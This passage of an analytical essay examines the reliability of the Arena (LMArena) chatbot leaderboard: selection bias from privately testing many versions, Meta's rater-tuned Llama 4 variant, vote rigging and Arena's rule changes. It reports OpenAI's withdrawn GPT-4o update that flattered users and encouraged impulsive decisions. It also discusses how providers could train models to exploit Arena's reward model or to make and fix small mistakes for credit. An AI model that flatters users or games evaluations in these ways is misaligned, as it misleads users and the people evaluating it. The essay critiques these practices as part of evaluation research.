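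$$\tfrac12\cdot\sigma\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.56\,\sigma.$$

With *N* versions, the chance that every score falls below a given level is the chance for one score raised to the power *N*. The expected gain is then

$$\sigma\, m_N,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t\,N\,\phi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{N-1}\,dt,$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below *t*. On Arena's scale, σ is about 347/√*n* after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents.

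| Versions tested | m_N | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Ties make scores less variable, so if a third of all votes were ties, the table's figure would fall to about 12.

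Singh and colleagues report much larger gains. In the main text of their paper, they give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but in a summary box they give about 100 points from testing ten. Gains that large would require the scores to have standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, respectively, far more than voting noise produces after 1,000 votes. Their simulation must therefore include large differences in the versions' true strengths. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of strengths arbitrarily, and that a benchmark is meant to find a provider's best model.

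That defence explains only part of the gain. Suppose 27 versions have true strengths with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The top-scoring version will score about 30 points above the average version's true strength, but it will really be only about 13 points stronger. Nobody outside Meta, Google and Arena knows how much the companies' versions really differed, because the scores from private testing haven't been published.

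New votes reduce the error that comes from luck. If a provider picks a version after 1,000 votes and Arena then collects 2,000 more, the first 1,000 make up a third of the total, so an expected error of 22 points shrinks to about seven. The expected error keeps shrinking as Arena adds votes, and it disappears immediately if Arena discards the old ones.

### Two entries, one model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

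LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, and complained that the paper had omitted them. The revised paper includes them, at roughly ±21 points for each copy. Two identical models with intervals that wide would score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time, so a gap of that size is ordinary noise. The gap still put one copy five places above the other, and a provider could have published only the higher score. Arena's newer rank spreads, described earlier, show ties like this to readers who check them.

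The 38-point gap between the two larger versions would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one more than the other.

### Unequal shares of the data

Arena showed some providers' models far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with maximums of 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka, a smaller company. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

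The dispute over open models' share of the data is partly about what counts as open. LMArena objected that the researchers had put this share at 8.8%, when it was 40.9%. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to models whose developers share everything needed to rebuild them and 29.7% to models for which only the weights are public. Together these make up 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

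Appearing more often doesn't by itself raise a model's score, but it gives the provider more of the prompts Arena's users write. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt users send to that model. Recent prompts are useful for preparing a model because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much Arena data help by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

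LMArena objects that these comparisons don't show a gain on Arena itself, because a judge model decided them on 500 fixed prompts. The researchers anticipated this objection, citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's rankings and Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and a model trained on Arena's data could improve more with the judge model than with voters. The experiment therefore makes a gain on Arena plausible but doesn't measure it.

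The paper's last charge is that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of retired models included only 47. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at those languages would keep a score based mainly on English prompts. LMArena promised to mark retired models and now keeps a public list. It currently claims that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however it samples models. This claim is too strong, because reweighting old votes can't determine how a retired model would have answered newer prompts.

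### The Llama 4 that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but the model that developers could download was a different one.

Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the ranked model's name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions, but readers had no indication that the score didn't apply to the public model. Meta described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality", according to AINews, and said it often experiments with different variants. LMArena replied that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear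 it had customised the model to appeal to human raters.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that these showed long, heavily formatted responses with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models ranked above it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

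Luck in choosing among 27 private versions would add about 22 points, or roughly three places near the top of the sample ranking described earlier, so it can't explain a drop of 30 places. Most of the drop must reflect a real difference in what voters thought of the two models. The change in rank doesn't show whether they preferred the experimental version for its style or for better content. To find out, experts could check the published responses for errors and judge them again with the formatting removed.

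### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

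The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These aren't pairwise comparisons, because a user rates one response without seeing another. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report testing the same update without the new reward, so its explanation is a judgment rather than a measured result.

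OpenAI used pairwise comparisons later, to check the finished model before release. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. These signals were positive, as were most of the company's automatic tests, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users seemed to like it.

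OpenAI doesn't give separate results for the side-by-side comparisons, so they may have favoured the update strongly or hardly at all. A larger trial probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy one flattering response but lose trust in the model after a month of them, and neither a rating nor a comparison of two responses records that loss of trust.

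OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. The episode is consistent with the earlier experiments in which models trained to win approval became more misleading. But it's weaker evidence about pairwise comparisons, because the new training signal came from ratings.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

Providers may still test several unreleased versions on Arena, see the results privately and publish only some of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time for each provider. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the only limit on the number of versions is the system's capacity. But once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the provider can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the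 score.

In its reply, Arena promised that for providers that had tested more than ten versions, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" label Arena introduced in September 2025 covers any model tested anonymously before release, even if the provider tested only one version. Arena's current rules keep the label until a model has "enough fresh votes" but don't give a number, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the selection effect remains when the label comes off.

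The rules also address what happened with Llama 4. A provider can now get a preliminary score for a model shortly before its official release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical and make the model public within two weeks. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

Arena has become less open about its votes. Arena, then called LMArena, promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since superseded, to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By April 2026, it was promising only "a fraction" of its data. It still says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data and code. With only some of the votes, an outsider can check that the code works but can't recalculate the current ranking.

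Arena's filters have become stricter. In January 2026, Arena began applying them more consistently to all votes and reported only minimal changes in the rankings. In May, it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into anonymous comparisons, after finding that a model had an advantage when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now corrects for this advantage. But the filter for unusual voters targets people who vote arbitrarily, so it may miss an organised campaign, whose votes would have a purpose. Arena's changelog doesn't give the number of users this filter removes.

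### Scores from a reward model and from agents' behaviour

Arena also uses a reward model trained on its users' votes to give new models preliminary scores, which it labels AutoEval. Arena has the new model answer prompts that users have already sent to other models. The reward model scores the old and new responses, and the difference between the scores is converted into a probability of winning. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes for the other models. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena replaces the AutoEval label once people have cast enough votes.

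Arena tested the method on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier votes. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the one from human votes. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that neighbouring models are in the right order. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on in a correct ranking of 40 models would still give a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.996. In Arena's other, more informative test, the reward model picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15.

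Neither test covers a model trained to exploit this reward model. A provider that could get enough AutoEval scores might learn the reward model's mistakes, as a policy does in RLHF.

Other new leaderboards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens during longer tasks, such as whether users download the files a model produces or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index that measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is complete.

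These measures have their own flaws. Agent Arena's first measure of how well models accept correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model had more chances to score if it made more mistakes and earned nothing if it made none. A measure of how models handle failed commands had the same fault. Arena found and replaced both within months and explained the changes publicly. If it had kept them, a provider could have gained by training a model to make small mistakes and fix them.

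Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Contrary Research, and is now a company. Arena says in its FAQ that it supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI companies. Some of these customers may be providers it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but there's no public evidence that payments have changed a model's rank.

### No confirmed case of organised vote rigging

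There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an organised group rigging Arena's votes. Arena's changelog, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists none. Singh and colleagues accuse providers of exploiting private testing, but they didn't study false votes.

The lack of reported campaigns is more reassuring the more likely Arena would be to detect and announce one. Someone who initially thinks there's a 30% chance that a campaign has taken place should lower that estimate to about 4% if Arena would detect and report one 90% of the time. If Arena would do so only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The true rate is unknown, but in the simulations described earlier, mixing in some ordinary votes was enough to hide most of an attack. Arena might also remove false votes without announcing it, to avoid embarrassment or to avoid teaching attackers how it caught them.

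Outsiders can't check the votes for manipulation themselves, because the datasets that Arena releases leave out comparisons with private models. Singh and colleagues also report that Arena had already processed some of the data they used, and such processing often removes suspicious votes. The missing comparisons matter because Arena tells providers when testing of an unreleased model begins and what its codename is, so an employee who wanted to promote the model would know when to start voting.

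If LMArena published every vote, as it once promised, researchers could recalculate the ranking and look for sudden swings in a model's results. They would also need the votes LMArena discarded, the time of each vote and a code linking votes from the same account or network to detect a single group voting through many accounts. LMArena couldn't safely publish all this, but it could give independent auditors access under a confidentiality agreement.

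The auditors could also measure the detection rate directly. With the agreement of one or two Arena managers, they could pay people to run small voting campaigns for a few models, without telling the staff who look for attackers, and then delete the votes. If the staff caught nearly all of these campaigns, finding no other campaigns would be strong evidence that real ones are rare.
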